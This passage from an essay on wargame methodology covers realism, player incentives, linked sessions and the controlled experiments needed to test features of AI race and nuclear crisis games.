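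Vivid detail may make hypothetical choices more like real ones, as it seemed to in FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment. A film of crowds outside a failing hospital might make players take a cyberattack more seriously. But it might also make them care too much about the hospital and too little about a danger the organizers described in one line.

Players can also be absorbed in a game without being absorbed in the situation it represents. Weuve and colleagues borrow the term "magic circle" for the place and time that a game creates, where its rules give things a meaning they don't have elsewhere. A player deep inside the circle may forget the facilitator and think only about Alphabet's customers, or only about the three points that Alphabet needs to win. Very intense games can distress players too. Britain's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub includes an assessment of "vicarious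 trauma" in *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, its plan for making analysis part of every stage of a game.

**Linked games.** If the same players return to the same game world a month later, they have some of the "tomorrow" that Rubel found missing. A president who broke a treaty would have to face the betrayed side again. Dal Bó's experiment gives indirect support, since people cooperated more when another round was possible. But a lucky die roll in the first session would affect all the later ones. Letchford and colleagues found that poor choices in the first round hurt players for the rest of even a short game, so they added a practice round without consequences. Players in a linked series would also learn the facilitator's habits, some would drop out, and there would still be a final session.

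**Rewards for faithful portrayal.** Organizers could pay a bonus to players whose decisions a panel of experts considers true to their role. No experiment seems to have tested this in a crisis game. Mummolo and Peterson's 25-cent bonus changed some people's answers, so a larger one would probably influence players, but it would push them toward the panel's idea of the role. If the experts believe that Beijing never compromises, a player who thinks it would compromise has to choose between honesty and the bonus. Paying for a good explanation of each decision, whatever it is, would reduce this pressure but not eliminate it.

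### What organizers have tested

NATO's guidance and recent work on experimental wargaming differ on how much a game can prove. NATO Allied Command Transformation says wargames are neither reproducible nor predictive, because no two groups of people decide alike, and recommends using them to find ideas that other methods can then test. It also advises organizers to give players goals and victory conditions unless setting their own goals is part of the exercise. This helps players understand their task, but it makes the artificial incentives discussed earlier a normal part of the design.

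Experimental wargamers reply that individual games don't need to be alike, because differences between groups tend to average out with enough sessions and random assignment. They are right, but running enough sessions usually requires a simpler game. Letchford and colleagues collected 479 games of SIGNAL partly by replacing human adjudicators with fixed rules, which also kept the staff's opinions out of the results. An AI game that lets players propose any policy would lose much of its purpose if software had to recognize every proposal.

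Schneider and colleagues' nuclear crisis game compromises between realism and control. Players discuss the crisis freely, but there is no opponent, so nobody has to invent an opponent's reactions. The Hoover Institution says the series has had more than 600 players since 2018, so organizers can repeat a fairly realistic discussion many times.

Both projects varied the players' weapons rather than a feature of play. People played SIGNAL both in person and online, which came close to testing such a feature by accident. The country without nuclear weapons won considerably more often in the board game, while the three countries won about equally often online. Board game players met face to face and had more time, and either difference might have affected how they played. But there were only about thirty board games, and Letchford and colleagues couldn't tell whether the result was more than chance.

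As of early December 2026, no organizer of an AI crisis game with human players seems to have published a test that changed one feature of play and nothing else. Fernández Domingos and Han had the necessary controls in their paid experiment but varied only the maximum risk. They suggest that future experiments try longer races and measures such as monitoring or a coordinated slowdown.

In Payne's tournament between language models, the games with a deadline also had different stories from the games without one. Researchers could easily separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story by removing the deadline from one set of briefings and changing nothing else. The result would show how models react to a known ending, but people might react differently.

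With people, the main obstacle is the number of sessions. Intelligence Rising ran 43 sessions in almost four years, and at that pace the 102 sessions needed for the hidden-end example would take about nine years. University and military courses could provide them sooner. In Small Wars Journal, one organizer described adding a social science experiment to a wargame that students at the US Joint Special Operations University already played in a planning course. Rohrer, in *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming*, suggests that students play a battle repeatedly under different versions of the rules and compare the results with the historical outcome. Nobody can make that comparison for a race to superhuman AI, but the repetition would still be useful. A course with 200 students in groups of eight would provide 25 sessions a term, or 100 in four terms. The organizers would then know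 how much a known ending affects students, and could run fewer sessions with officials to see whether the effect is roughly similar.
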